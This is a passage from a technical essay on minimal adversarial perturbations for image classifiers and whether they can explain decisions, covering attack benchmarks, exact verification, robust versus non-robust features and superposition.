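Minimizing L0 would give the shortest list of changed values, but L0 has no useful gradient because it counts only whether each value changed, not by how much. Carlini and Wagner therefore run their L2 search, freeze the pixels that had little effect on the result, and repeat the search on the rest until it fails. They call the remaining set "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", meaning that a smaller set of different pixels may exist.

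Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth stand-in:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.3 in one value adds 0.99 to the sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The search can now follow a slope, but on its own it spreads tiny changes over all the values. σ-zero therefore resets any change below a threshold to zero after every step. It raises the threshold while the label is flipped and lowers it when the label reverts.

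On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, σ-zero flipped the label of half the photographs by changing at most five colour values, of which each pixel has three. The closest competitor needed seven and took about 200 times as long. For a robust model, the median was as high as 23. Five values are few enough to list, but a list of values scattered over a photograph may not explain much.

### How close the searches come to the best known answer

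New attacks are usually published with comparisons that favour them, on models and settings their designers chose. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a selection of those implementations on four ImageNet classifiers, all under the same conditions. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, although its own breakdown (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) adds up to 650.

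For every image they took the shortest distance that any method had found as the reference. Their optimality score compares areas under curves, but for a single classifier it amounts to this. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest reference distance in the test set, $d_i$ the distance a method found for image $i$ (counted as $\varepsilon_0$ if longer), and $d_i^*$ the reference. The score is then the average of $\varepsilon_0 - d_i$ divided by the average of $\varepsilon_0 - d_i^*$, over the images that the classifier labels correctly to begin with. A method that always matches the reference gets 100%. These were the two best methods for each norm on CIFAR-10:

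| Norm | Best method | Optimality | Second | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN | 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | APGD | 92.9% |
| L-infinity | APGD, several targets | 97.6% | APGD | 97.5% |

APGD is projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size, here with a search over budgets added. DDN and FMN shrink the allowed size slightly whenever the label is flipped and enlarge it when it isn't. PDPGD adjusts the weight between size and label as it goes. On ImageNet the best scores were higher, at 99.8% for L0 and 99.2% for L-infinity. No method reached 100% under any norm, so for some images a different method always found something shorter. (Cinà is the first author of both σ-zero and the benchmark, though the lead under L0 is wide.)

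These percentages can understate how much longer than necessary a method's perturbations are. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 10, the reference distance for an image is 1 and a method finds a distance of 2, the image contributes 8 instead of 9. The method loses only 11%, even though its perturbation is twice as long as the reference. The reference is also only the best of many approximate answers.

A method's performance also depends on its implementation and loss function. APGD under L1 scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in another library, which restarted the search five times and used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. Under L2 on ImageNet, two versions of APGD with different loss functions scored 95.9% and 36.2%. A widely used version of DeepFool scored 40.6% under L2 on CIFAR-10. Two people who explain the same decision with different versions of one method may well be looking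 at different perturbations.

### Proving the minimum

Only an exact solver can say how far the best known answers are from the true ones. The difficulty for such a solver lies in the units that replace negative values with zero, called rectified linear units or ReLUs. Suppose that the input $z$ of such a unit can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. Tjeng and colleagues describe the output $y$ with four inequalities and a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

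$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

With $a = 0$, the second and third constraints force $y$ to be 0. With $a = 1$, the first and fourth force $y$ to equal $z$. Once every switch is set, the network is linear and the nearest input that flips the classification is easy to compute. The search becomes a mixed-integer program, a linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. There may be $2^k$ settings of $k$ switches, but the solver can discard large groups at once by proving that nothing in the group beats the best answer so far.

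A unit needs a switch only if its input can change sign within the region searched. The number of such units affects solving time more than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues checked two digit classifiers for changes in the predicted class within an L-infinity distance of 0.1. Both had 4,804 units and differed only in their training. One had an average of 121 units whose input could change sign and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. The largest network they handled had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images.

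Those checks used a fixed, small distance. Finding the minimum is harder because the search region must be large enough to include an input that the network classifies differently, and in a larger region more ReLU units could be either active or inactive. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) computed exact L1 minima, but this was manageable only for the smaller digit networks.

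In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) evaluated an approximate search by comparing its results with the proven minimum perturbation. They used Reluplex, a satisfiability solver, which determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. They used it to check whether any perturbation within a given distance changed the network's output to a chosen label, and narrowed the distance to a precision of 0.001. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units and recognised 97% of digits correctly. They tested ten images, with all nine wrong labels as targets for each.

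Under L-infinity, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the changes found by Carlini and Wagner's search averaged 0.042, while the proven minimum averaged 0.038, and the average gap per case was about 12%. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the gap was again about 12% under L-infinity and 6% under L1. In many individual cases, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the answer found. The finished cases were also probably the easier ones, since the search's average distance over all 90 was 0.063. I think the 12% gap is encouraging for measuring robustness, where an average is often enough, but much less so for explaining a single decision.

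### What an overlong answer does to the list of features

The loan applicant from the linear example shows that a change slightly longer than the minimum can include an irrelevant feature. The smallest L2 change that flips the label cuts debt by 1.6 and arrears by 1.2, and its length is 2. Also cutting the years at the address by 1 increases the length to 2.24, or 12% more. This longer change still flips the label, but it includes a feature to which the classifier gives no weight.

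Larger errors can make the search identify the wrong feature. The smallest L1 change that flips the label reduces only the debt, by 2.5. A search that misses this minimum might instead return a reduction of 3.33 in the arrears, which also flips the label. The true minimum is 25% smaller, a gap well within what Carlini and colleagues observed.

For real classifiers, the number of changed values gives some idea of the problem. Cinà, Villani and colleagues ran six L0 attacks on a robust digit classifier whose images have 784 pixels. All six changed the classification of more than 99% of the images, but the median number of pixels changed was 9 for σ-zero and 18, 24, 42, 57 and 89 for the others. Even if the 89 pixels included all 9 of σ-zero's, at least 80 of them would be unnecessary. The comparison doesn't measure how much the sets of pixels overlap, which we would most like to know.

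Getting the same answer from several random starting points does not show that the search has found the smallest perturbation, because every run can reach the same local minimum. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, random steps before the search did "not help significantly", whereas a small step towards the proven minimum was enough for the search to find it. If the search did badly for one target label, it often did badly for others on the same image. For a "9" on the adversarially trained network, the proven minima were 21% to 47% better than the search's answers.

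Undoing the changes one at a time is a more useful check and takes less computation. If the label stays flipped when the years at the address go back to their original value, that change wasn't needed and can be dropped. This removes features that don't contribute to the flip, but it can't turn a perturbation that changes arrears into the shorter one that changes debt.

### Explanations that come with a proof

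Some uses require a guarantee about which features matter within a stated range, rather than the exact distance. As the theory of flipping and sufficient sets suggests, one procedure can provide evidence about both. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) goes through the features one by one and keeps a growing group that are free to vary by up to $\epsilon$. It uses a verifier, a program that either proves that no flip exists in a region or finds one, to check whether freeing each new feature as well could change the label. If not, the feature joins the free group; otherwise it goes into the explanation, along with the flipping input that the verifier found. The finished explanation is a minimal sufficient set for changes of up to $\epsilon$.

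If there are several such sets, the order of the features decides which one the procedure returns. For the loan applicant and changes of up to 2, the sets are {debt} and {arrears}. If the procedure starts with debt, the verifier finds that debt alone can remove only 8 of the 10 points, so the procedure adds debt to the free group. Adding arrears brings the total to 14, which is enough for a flip, so the explanation is {arrears}. Starting with arrears gives {debt}. The flipping input attached to arrears also changes debt, so it doesn't show that changing arrears alone can flip the label. Wu and colleagues order the features by how sensitive the output is to each, which tends to give smaller explanations. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) improved both size and speed.

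One of Wu and colleagues' explanations, for a handwritten "2", contains black background pixels as well as white ones from the digit. They suggest that the classifier needs the pixels on the left and in the middle to be black to rule out a "0" or a "3". A method that only highlights the visible stroke would miss the role of these background pixels.

Verifiers often run out of time on larger networks. The usual response was to include every undecided feature in the explanation, which kept the guarantee but could make the explanation cover much of the image. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) instead sorts features into three groups: those the verifier proved harmless, those for which it found a flip in the prediction, and those it could not decide. The undecided features stay free to vary in later queries. For a digit classifier with about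 230,000 ReLUs, the old kind of explanation was too large to be informative, while the pixels with a known flip covered a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable change of digit.

Their small worked example, a tumour classifier with nine inputs, shows why one shouldn't read too much into the groups. The old procedure counts the eighth input as harmless. Under the new one, the verifier finds a change to it that flips the classification, because the undecided seventh input can now change too. Whether an input counts as harmless therefore depends on which other inputs can vary.

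Another way to make proofs feasible is to choose a model that is easier to verify. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) checks these networks one at a time and needs only a logarithmic number of queries. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models in which some networks take several features as input. It also proves that finding the *smallest* sufficient set for such models is hard in a stronger sense than NP-hard, even if each network takes only a few features. Both papers, the second from November 2026, say that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, so it is not yet feasible to prove which pixels matter to the image classifiers people actually use.

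### Searching with only some features free

So far the search has chosen which features to change. One can also choose them in advance, hold the rest fixed, and measure how far the chosen features must move to flip the label. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh et al., 2021) uses this distance to rank sets of features. For the loan applicant, the L2 distance is 2.5 when only debt can change and 3.33 when only arrears can change. Changing only the years at the address never flips the label. Debt therefore ranks first, arrears second and years at the address last.

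Hsieh and colleagues look for the features that most robustly support a prediction, meaning those that, when held fixed, most increase the distance the remaining features must move to flip it. Fixing debt raises the loan applicant's distance from 2 to 3.33, while fixing arrears raises it only to 2.5. A targeted version of the search finds the features that separate the current label from a chosen alternative.

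Unlike reading features off a single perturbation, this method measures each candidate separately, including arrears, which the smallest L1 change leaves out. However, freeing more features can never increase the distance, so only sets of equal size can be compared fairly. Measuring features one at a time also misses redundant ones, such as b and c in the rule "a and (b or c)". These show up only when both are freed together, and there are soon too many pairs and larger sets to test them all.

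On a network, each of these distances comes from an approximate search, so the errors carry over into the ranking. If the search returned 3.57 for debt when the true distance was 2.5, which is 30% smaller, arrears would move into first place.

Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018), in *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, look for the largest changes that keep the label instead of the smallest that alter it. They give each feature a range and maximize the total width of the ranges, requiring the label to hold for every combination of values within them. Features with narrow ranges count as important. By treating the classifier's scores as linear near the input, they reduce the problem to a linear program. In a test on 200 animal photographs, they greyed out the pixels rated least important, and few labels changed even with half the pixels gone.

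Total width is a questionable objective, though. Suppose each of the loan applicant's features can move by at most 2 in either direction. The label stays the same as long as the reductions remove fewer than 10 points, so the program favours reductions that remove the fewest points per unit. Reducing the years at the address removes no points, so that feature gets its full range. Reducing arrears removes 3 points per unit, and arrears also gets its full range, which uses 6 points. The remaining 4 points allow debt to fall by only 1. Debt therefore comes out as important, but arrears gets an importance of zero, the same as the years at the address, which the classifier ignores.

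## Experiments on what label-changing perturbations contain

The faint noise that flips an ordinary image classifier's label may alter patterns that help the classifier label normal photographs, or it may alter patterns that have a large weight but play no part in labeling those photographs. Nobody can tell which by looking at the noise, but researchers can investigate by training a new network on images in which the perturbation is the only clue to the label, then testing that network on normal photographs.

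### Why the search favours fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran this experiment. They use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two labels, coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if, for some $\gamma > 0$,

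$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations and the infimum takes the most damaging one for each input. A non-robust feature is useful on unchanged inputs but fails this test.

An example based on a case that Ilyas and his co-authors analyse shows why a search for the smallest change mainly changes non-robust features. Suppose feature A averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. B's averages are ten times closer together, but its values also vary ten times less, so the two features separate the labels equally well. If both are normally distributed and independent, the best classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 10 for B.

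For a typical input, (1, 0.1), each feature contributes 1 point to a margin of 2. The smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is about (−0.02, −0.20), which hardly changes A but moves B from one label's average to the other's. Someone using this change to identify the decisive feature would pick B and miss that the classifier gets half its evidence from A.

### Training a network on the wrong labels

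To find out whether real image classifiers use patterns like B, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have ten possible labels. For each training image $x$ they chose a new label $t$ and searched for

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \; L(x', t),$$

where the loss $L$ is small when the network is confident in $t$. The L2 limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of about 2 brightness steps out of 255 in each colour value. A photograph of a dog still looked like a dog, but the network labelled it "cat", and the researchers gave it the label "cat" too. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on unchanged photographs with the correct labels.

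In the experiments, new labels were assigned either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats. The random labels had almost no connection with what a person can see in the images. Under the fixed rule, the visible content predicted the wrong label, so a network that learned from that content would call real dogs "cat" and score close to zero on the test.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet classes |
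|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet groups. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs and predict their labels. This is hard to reconcile with Delzer and Bender's view that such perturbations carry no information about the concepts a model relies on, unless "concepts" means only those people can recognise.

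Later groups got the same result with different accuracies. On CIFAR-10, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with labels set by a fixed rule (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026). Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon reached 46.8% and 21.9% (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 2021).

Part of the accuracy with random labels comes from visible features. A perturbation towards "cat" can add a faint trace of visible cat features along with the hidden ones, and a new network can learn from that trace. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this leak explains at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. This leak cannot so easily explain the results with a fixed rule, because there the visible content of the whole image works against the correct answer.

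The experiment also provides only limited evidence about explanations. It shows that tens of thousands of perturbations together contain useful patterns, but it doesn't show which part of a particular perturbation is useful, or how much that part contributed to the image's original label. Checking this requires a model whose decisive feature the researcher already knows, for instance because they planted it. The perturbations were also not minimal, because the search used its whole budget to make the network confident in the new label, whereas a minimal perturbation stops at the decision boundary.

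### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran showed that perturbations without any useful pattern also exist. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), the search has to change the label on one network $f$ while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, keep the correct label $y$:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big].$$

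With changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the search still made $f$ output the target label for 98.6% of images. A freshly trained network assigned the target label to 0.8% of these perturbed images, compared with 52.1% of images perturbed by ordinary projected gradient descent.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule for shifting the labels. A new network trained on images with ordinary perturbations reached 23.7% accuracy on normal photographs, while one trained on images with his perturbations reached 2.5%, well below chance. The second network had learned from the visible content and applied the rule, so it gave the shifted label to 75.9% of normal photographs.

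He also built a dataset that contains no fragile pattern, on any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of them have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier could tell them apart even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test image. The tiny perturbations that fool the finished network therefore reflect how it bent its boundary around the mislabelled examples, not the difference between black and white.

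Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never claimed that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations neither fooled other networks nor helped train a new one, which fits their explanation of why adversarial examples transfer. In their original experiment, the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images also mislabelled the first network's adversarial examples most often.

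So both kinds exist, and for someone who wants to read features off a minimal perturbation it matters how common each is. Crawford and colleagues measured this by training four extra copies of a network from different random starts. They compared the copies' average output before and after the perturbation, using a standard distance between probability distributions (Jensen–Shannon), and divided it by the typical distance between real images with the old and new labels:

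$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y,\,t}}.$$

A value of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' output as much as swapping in a real image of the new class would. A value near 0 means it hardly changed their output, and so exploited a quirk of one network. The table gives the share of successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10.

| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary network | Robust network |
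|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | 3.5% |

This is a particular problem for minimal perturbations. A budget of 3/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 94.1% to 3.7%, so almost every image has a label-changing perturbation within the range where 40% to 64% of such perturbations were quirks. The relabelling experiment used larger changes, so a search that stops at the first flip will return something with no counterpart in the data more often than that experiment did.

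One can check a perturbation with fairly little compute by trying it on other copies of the network, or by applying the small rotations, crops and colour changes used in training to the perturbed image. In Crawford and colleagues' test, images with ordinary perturbations of up to 16/255 kept their new label 95.1% of the time under such changes, while images with perturbations designed not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and mostly went back to the original label.

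Training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights that still work well when they change slightly, can also reduce the number of quirks. It cut the share of quirks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L2 change needed to alter the patterns the copies shared stayed at 0.38. Minimal perturbations of such a network might therefore be more informative even though its features are no more robust, which seems worth testing directly.

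The measure treats agreement between networks as the sign of a real feature. If one network learned a useful pattern that the others missed, the measure would count a change to that pattern as a quirk. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between quirks and features.

### What the hidden patterns might be

If ordinary networks do use patterns that people can't see, are these patterns good for anything except predicting labels? Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that they are not. They did not use the relabelled images. Instead they took another construction from Ilyas and colleagues, which starts from an unrelated image and changes it until a network's internal activity matches its activity for a chosen training image:

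$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

Here $g$ gives the values in the network's last layer before the scores. If the network is robust, the new image contains mainly features that a robust network uses. If the network is ordinary, the new image contains the features that the ordinary network uses, but it still looks like what the search started from, either the unrelated image or noise.

Li and his co-authors trained networks on both sets of images in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the network learned without labels by matching differently edited versions of the same image, filling in missing patches, or removing noise. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after the same training on normal images. The lowest of the four ratios on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for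 non-robust ones. The two ratios were close, at 0.854 and 0.823, in Ilyas and colleagues' results, which came only from training with labels.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

That is a reasonable objection to the features if one wants networks that see as people do. It matters much less for explaining a classifier already trained with labels, because the explanation only has to show whether that particular classifier uses the pattern. A watermark that happens to appear on smiling faces is also useless for most other purposes, but a classifier may still rely on it.

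Springer and colleagues tested whether non-robust features respond to artefacts of the data that have nothing to do with the object, or to small pieces of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which is easy to alter without disturbing the whole dog. They trained networks on images relabelled so that mostly non-robust features could help predict the new labels, then tested the networks on images rebuilt to contain only a robust network's features. If the non-robust features were all unrelated artefacts, the networks should do no better than guessing.

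On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with random new labels scored between 21% and 23% on images rebuilt from robust networks. The stricter version, which used a fixed rule to assign labels, scored only 11% to 14%, against 10% for guessing. The effect was clearer on the nine ImageNet groups, at 24% to 31% with random labels and 22% to 24% with a fixed rule, against 11% for guessing. The fixed-rule results are stronger than they look because the visible content should have pushed the scores below guessing. Still, the scores are low and support only the claim that some non-robust features overlap with recognisable ones, and a person looking at the noise cannot tell which parts of it do.

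### Interference between overlapping features

The experiments so far treat a perturbation as a change to one or more patterns, each with its own connection to the label. Superposition suggests that a feature without such a connection could also affect a decision, because its direction inside the network happens to overlap with the directions that matter for that decision.

Stevinson and colleagues work this out for a small linear network. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. An encoder $W_e$ compresses the evidence $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $h = W_e x$, and the score of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h$. The margin of class $k$ over class $j$ is then

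$$z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j)^\top W_e \, x,$$

which is a linear classifier with weights $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$. From the formula for linear classifiers, the best L2 change is proportional to those weights:

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

In training, the network learned to store the evidence for class $i$ roughly along $w_i$, the direction it uses to compute that class's score. The size of the change to that evidence is therefore proportional to $|w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)|$.

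Suppose there are three classes but only two dimensions, with cat at (1, 0), dog at (0, 1) and ship at (0.6, 0.8). The difference between dog and cat is (−1, 1). The best change for turning a cat into a dog lowers the evidence for cat by 1 unit, raises the evidence for dog by 1 and raises the evidence for ship by 0.2. Adding ship evidence helps because each unit adds 0.8 to the dog score and only 0.6 to the cat score, even though ships have nothing to do with cats or dogs. This overlap does little harm on normal data, since few photographs of cats contain ships.

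With three classes, the ship contributes little to the perturbation. But suppose a larger network had 100 unrelated classes, each overlapping with the dog–cat difference by 0.2. Their changes would add $100 \times 0.2^2 = 4$ to the squared length of the perturbation, while cat and dog together would add 2. Two thirds of the squared length would come from unrelated features, which could well look like noise.

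Projected gradient descent found perturbations that closely matched this formula (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97). Stevinson and colleagues also removed the overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that flipped the label also changed which class actually had the most evidence. When they forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

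Their transfer results complicate the use of agreement between networks as a sign of a real feature. They trained pairs of networks on three versions of the data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5% of perturbations transferred from one to the other. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every network learned almost the same arrangement, up to a rotation, and 98% transferred. A rotation $Q$ makes no difference to the best change, because it cancels:

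$$(Q w_i)^\top (Q w_k - Q w_j) = w_i^\top Q^\top Q \,(w_k - w_j) = w_i^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

A perturbation can thus work on many networks because they share the same accidental overlaps. In Crawford and colleagues' test, such a perturbation would count as a change to real features.

How much of this applies to image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a series of patches, and inserted a narrow layer (a bottleneck) just before the scores. For each attack from a source class $s$ to a target class $t$ they computed two profiles with one number per class $c$:

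$$a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta, \qquad r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

The experiment compares two estimates of how much the perturbation should change each class's score. The first comes from the slope at the original image, and the second comes from the overlaps. The correlation between them excludes the source and target classes, because including those would have made the match look better than it was. In one case, a perturbation that changed the label from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, much as predicted.

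| Width of the bottleneck (CIFAR-10, ten classes) | Correlation of the profiles | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The correlation is strongest in a network with a two-dimensional bottleneck, which few people would want to use. Some of that correlation may come from the geometry of the test, because a successful attack must move the internal representation at least partly in the direction of $w_t - w_s$, and two dimensions leave few other directions for the rest of the movement. Without a bottleneck, the correlation rose from 0.14 at the lowest setting of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to 0.79 at the highest, which left the network using only about 6 of its 384 dimensions. With 100 classes, the correlation fell less, from 0.61 to 0.34, as the bottleneck widened from 20 to 100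 dimensions, so overlap may matter more for classifiers with many labels.

Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and that an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change. Their analysis also covers only the last layer, where the features are the classes and so are already known.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a bolder case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. If each feature is rarely active, such a network stores more of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. As they made the features rarer, superposition increased. The damage that a small perturbation could do also increased, with one temporary dip. Training on perturbed inputs reduced superposition, and the robust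 network they examined had about half as much overlap between features as its ordinary counterpart.

Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction in a real classifier. They had no way to change the superposition in a ResNet18, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a small number of active features. They assumed that it does worse when there is more superposition, and it rebuilt the activity of robust models more accurately. Adversarial examples also activated more of the autoencoder's features than normal images did, 351 against 126 in the last stage of the ResNet18. This is expected if a perturbation makes many small changes to overlapping features, although unusual inputs of any kind might need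 more features to describe them. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that adversarial examples may have other causes, whose relative size they can't estimate.

If interference does play a part, better optimisation will not solve the problem it creates. Undoing the changes one at a time removes features that don't help flip the label, but it would keep the ship evidence, which does help and, in sufficient quantity, changes the label. The ship is still a poor explanation because it plays almost no part in how the network tells normal cats from normal dogs, and one can only find that out by looking at normal cats and dogs.

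### Models whose perturbations people can recognise

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define a visual counterfactual as the image within a fixed L2 distance of the original for which the classifier's confidence in the target label is highest. With an ordinary classifier, the confidence rises sharply but only fine-grained noise appears, whereas with a robust one, parts of the target class become visible.

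Adversarial training alone leaves a classifier overconfident about images that belong to none of its classes. Augustin and colleagues therefore also trained their model on perturbed versions of such images, to keep its confidence on them low. On CIFAR-10, the model's average confidence in its top class for unrelated images was 34%, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary adversarial training. With this added training, a rise in confidence in a counterfactual tends to mean that something recognisable has appeared in the image.

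The effect doesn't depend on adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

The network inside the averaged classifier was trained on images with random noise, but not on adversarial perturbations. Changes to ImageNet photographs again produced recognisable features of the target class. The search tended to produce a single object when the average included more noise, and scattered pieces of the object over the picture when it included less.

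All of these perturbations had an L2 length of 40, roughly a tenth of the brightness range per colour value at the usual image size, so they are far from minimal. Their size alone doesn't explain the difference, because when Kaur and colleagues allowed the same length for perturbations made with an ordinary network, the images only became grainier.

*Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers one explanation for why people can recognise what some models' gradients show. A change to an image can either follow the data manifold, where realistic images lie, or leave it. If a model's scores hardly respond to changes that leave the manifold, its gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold and points towards another realistic image, which people can recognise. On this view, a model needs robustness off the manifold more than along it. Too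 much robustness in every direction also suppresses differences that matter and makes the model less accurate.

For example, changing the lender's fourth box moves the form off the data manifold. Training on perturbed forms would correct the box's weight, because small changes to the box would then cause large errors.

Ilyas and colleagues' analysis of normally distributed classes gives a more exact picture of what robust training does to features A and B. The robust classifier behaves as if the variances in the data, $\Sigma_*$, were larger than they are:

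$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the training perturbations get larger. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance of A goes from 1 to 2.62, and that of B from 0.01 to 1.11. The weights, which were 1 and 10, become 0.38 and 0.09. The smallest change that flips the label is now about five times as long and falls mostly on A. The data are the same and B predicts the label as well as before, but the robust classifier has largely stopped using it.

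### Whether a robust model explains an ordinary one

That example also shows the problem with using a robust model to explain an ordinary one. The robust classifier's perturbation points to A because robust training reduced the role of B, but the ordinary classifier still gets half its evidence from B. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that this has to be fixed during training.

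Replacing the ordinary model with a robust one avoids the problem, because the explanation is then about the model that makes the decisions. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Augustin and colleagues' best compromise on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 96.2% for an ordinary network.

If the ordinary model stays in use, it matters how similar the robust model is to it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 unchanged ImageNet photographs. Both were right on 66.1% and both wrong on 19.6%. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0%, and only the robust one on 4.3%. The two therefore gave different labels on at least one photograph in seven, or one in five with a more strongly robust model. On those photographs, an explanation of one network's label cannot explain the other's.

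Zhang and colleagues also filtered fine detail out of the photographs. On images that only the ordinary network had classified correctly, a strong filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%, so its correct answers mostly depended on detail that the robust network could not use. On images that both had classified correctly, the ordinary network kept 85.1% accuracy under a milder filter. On images that only the robust network had classified correctly, the milder filter raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0 to 31.8%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that fine detail had led it to wrong answers. Some of the gain probably arises because the ordinary network started with all of these images wrong, so altering them could only correct errors, especially in borderline cases. This is consistent with their finding that a 2% crop removes a third of the images from this group while about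 as many others enter it.

However, ordinary networks evidently also respond to many of the recognisable features that robust networks use. When Springer and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 test images so that only a robust network's features could predict the label, an ordinary network labelled between 56% and 80% of them correctly, depending on how robust the source network was. Researchers can therefore use a robust model to find a candidate feature, then make the same edit and check whether the ordinary classifier's label changes. Some later methods include the robust model in the search itself, using it to measure distance or steer the edit while checking whether the ordinary classifier's label has flipped.

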